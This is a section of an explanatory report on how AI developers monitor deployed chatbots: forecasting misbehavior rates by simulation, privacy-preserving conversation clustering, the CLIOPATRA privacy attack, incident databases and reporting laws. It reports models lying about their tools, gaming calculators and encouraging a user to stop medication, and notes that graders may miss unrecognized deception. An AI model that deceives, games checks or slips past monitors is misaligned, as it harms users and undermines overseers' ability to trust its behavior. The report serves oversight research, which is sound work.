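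Forecasts for known problems varied in quality. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behavior | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
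| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but it missed a large rise in emotional reliance and underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated setup and the real product, such as how tools worked. They think better engineering could fix many of these.

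OpenAI's usual alternative is to test a model on difficult prompts, which are ones that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test could not show a change. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

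A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of 20 behaviors, but its average error was no lower. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed a lot. That comparison favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change can't do well where there was a large change, and a company doesn't know in advance which behaviors will change a lot.

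An accurate forecast also doesn't prove that the grader works. The same grader produces the forecast and the later measurement, so if it never recognizes a certain kind of deception, both figures will be zero and the forecast will look perfect. The researchers also concluded that no new kind of misbehavior appeared in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers in real traffic, but this assumes that their audit catches any problem that appears at least ten times in the sample. A company most needs to know whether an audit can do that for an unfamiliar problem.

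Harm that builds up over weeks is hard to simulate because the new model writes only one answer, and everything before it comes from a conversation with an older model. If the new model would have encouraged the man to stop his tablets in the first week, the simulation can't show how he would have replied or what he would have done next. Early experiments that simulated several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments concerned misbehavior that a grader can recognize in one answer.

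Sampling can also miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

### The privacy objection

These methods require software to read more of what people write. A toxicity classifier checks a message only for toxicity, while Clio describes the whole conversation. A system that can find an unexpected group of spammers could also find a group of political dissidents, and Tamkin and colleagues list interference with civil liberties among the risks.

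Anthropic's main reply is that analysts see groups, not individual conversations. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final group descriptions. But this also means analysts can't check whether a description is right. In 2026, Anthropic discarded the answers to one question in a study because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups.

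For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off two of these protections, the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results to accounts. This makes it easier to find and ban a few abusers, but it weakens the answer to the privacy objection. Privacy limits can also change over time. In 2024, Clio did not support analysis by location. By October 2026, Anthropic was using the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to report on conversations in the United States. A country has too many users for such a report to identify anyone, but users have to trust Anthropic not to report on smaller areas.

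The protections may also fail. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, built a local copy of Clio and filled it with public chats and invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a few facts about a person and planted conversations in the system could recover that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attack worked less often when the system analyzed more conversations.

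Anthropic thinks such an attack is possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It publishes the dates of a study only afterward, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from an enormous number of conversations. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users in data it was about to publish, and the team couldn't. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't test an attacker who plants conversations, and that giving outside researchers access means more people know a study's design.

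Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which would protect users better but hide more of the rare problems. If the minimum rose from 50 to 500, a problem that affects 0.002% of conversations would reach it only in a sample of about 25 million conversations.

Another option is a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. *Urania* (2025) describes a system of this kind and criticizes Clio because its exact level of protection is hard to define. In its simplest form, the guarantee limits how much one conversation can affect what the system publishes:

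chance of a result with the conversation ≤ e^ε × chance of that result without it

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. Suppose ε is 1, and the system reports a medication problem 1 time in 1,000 when no conversation contains one. If one conversation contains the problem, the chance of a report can rise to at most about 2.7 in 1,000. With five, it can rise to at most about 150 in 1,000. The guarantee protects the man with the tablets because his conversation alone can hardly ever reveal the problem.

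Some business customers don't want the developer to keep any of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system that checks for misuse while the data stays in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from fall 2026. If every customer holds its own data, a pattern spread thinly across many customers may be harder to notice.

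### Letting outsiders ask the questions

A company can also widen its search by letting other people choose what to look for. For Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the studies and gave the teams only the groups and totals. It could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not otherwise control what the teams published.

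Contrary to earlier research, the Stanford team found that more than half of conversations involved people handing over tasks with serious consequences. Anthropic writes that the teams pursued studies it wouldn't have thought to design, which matters because what the teams can show depends on the questions they choose.

The privacy protections made the work slow and expensive. Anthropic's researchers refine their questions over weeks, but each new set of results for outsiders would have needed another privacy review. The teams practiced on the public WildChat conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also altered or removed groups of conversations that showed how people got around its safeguards. These groups contained 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's. The data excluded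 business customers.

Outsiders can do some of this work without a company's help. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, for each of three models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often about 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so it will probably become less useful as people find new uses for chatbots.

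### Evidence from outside the logs

Some failures don't appear in any conversation. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that a company's own teams have the deepest access to a system, but users and outside researchers often see behavior that controlled tests miss. Complaints revealed ChatGPT's flattery and Claude's faulty servers, but people rarely complain about harm they haven't noticed.

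Public incident databases collect cases from many companies. Rao and colleagues list three, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each database has its own criteria, and researchers don't agree on what counts as an AI incident. The dependence on news coverage that a NIST workshop participant pointed out also limits what the databases record. Roughly:

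recorded incidents = all incidents × share the press covers × share that fits the database's criteria

News coverage has its own streetlight effect. Reporters are likely to write about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, and much less likely to write about 1,000 people who each took a slightly wrong dose. After a well-known lawsuit, they may also look for similar cases, and the database will then show a rise even if no more people are harmed. Like Bajaj's collection, a database can show that a kind of failure exists but not how common it is.

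When an AI system's outputs are public, outsiders can estimate how common a problem is by sampling them. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied a random sample of 20,000 of the approximately 4.6 million images that xAI's chatbot Grok posted on the social network X over 11 days. About 65% of the sample were sexualized, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample also included 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which implies a less certain total of about 23,000, since chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

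The group did not analyze the prompts, so its figures don't show how many images altered photographs of real people without their consent. But the sample didn't depend on xAI's classifiers, complaints or press reports. Nobody outside a company can sample its users' private conversations this way.

Field studies, in which researchers observe people using AI in ordinary life or work, can measure what neither logs nor public outputs contain. They can also check conclusions drawn from logs. To measure how much time Claude saves programmers, METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. It compared these estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that they were correlated. A similar check for the man with the tablets would be to ask a random sample of users about their health some months later. Participants in the NIST workshops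 repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies, which suggests that many companies don't know how to run them.

### What companies must report

Laws can reduce the dependence on news coverage by requiring companies to report incidents themselves. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly.

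The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

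California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition mainly covers catastrophic risks, stolen models and loss of control, so it would rarely include harm to a single user.

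The false police tip probably falls outside both laws, because it injured nobody. The hospital admission of the man who stopped his tablets might count as a serious incident in the EU if the chatbot's encouragement contributed to it, but the developer would first have to learn that he was in the hospital.
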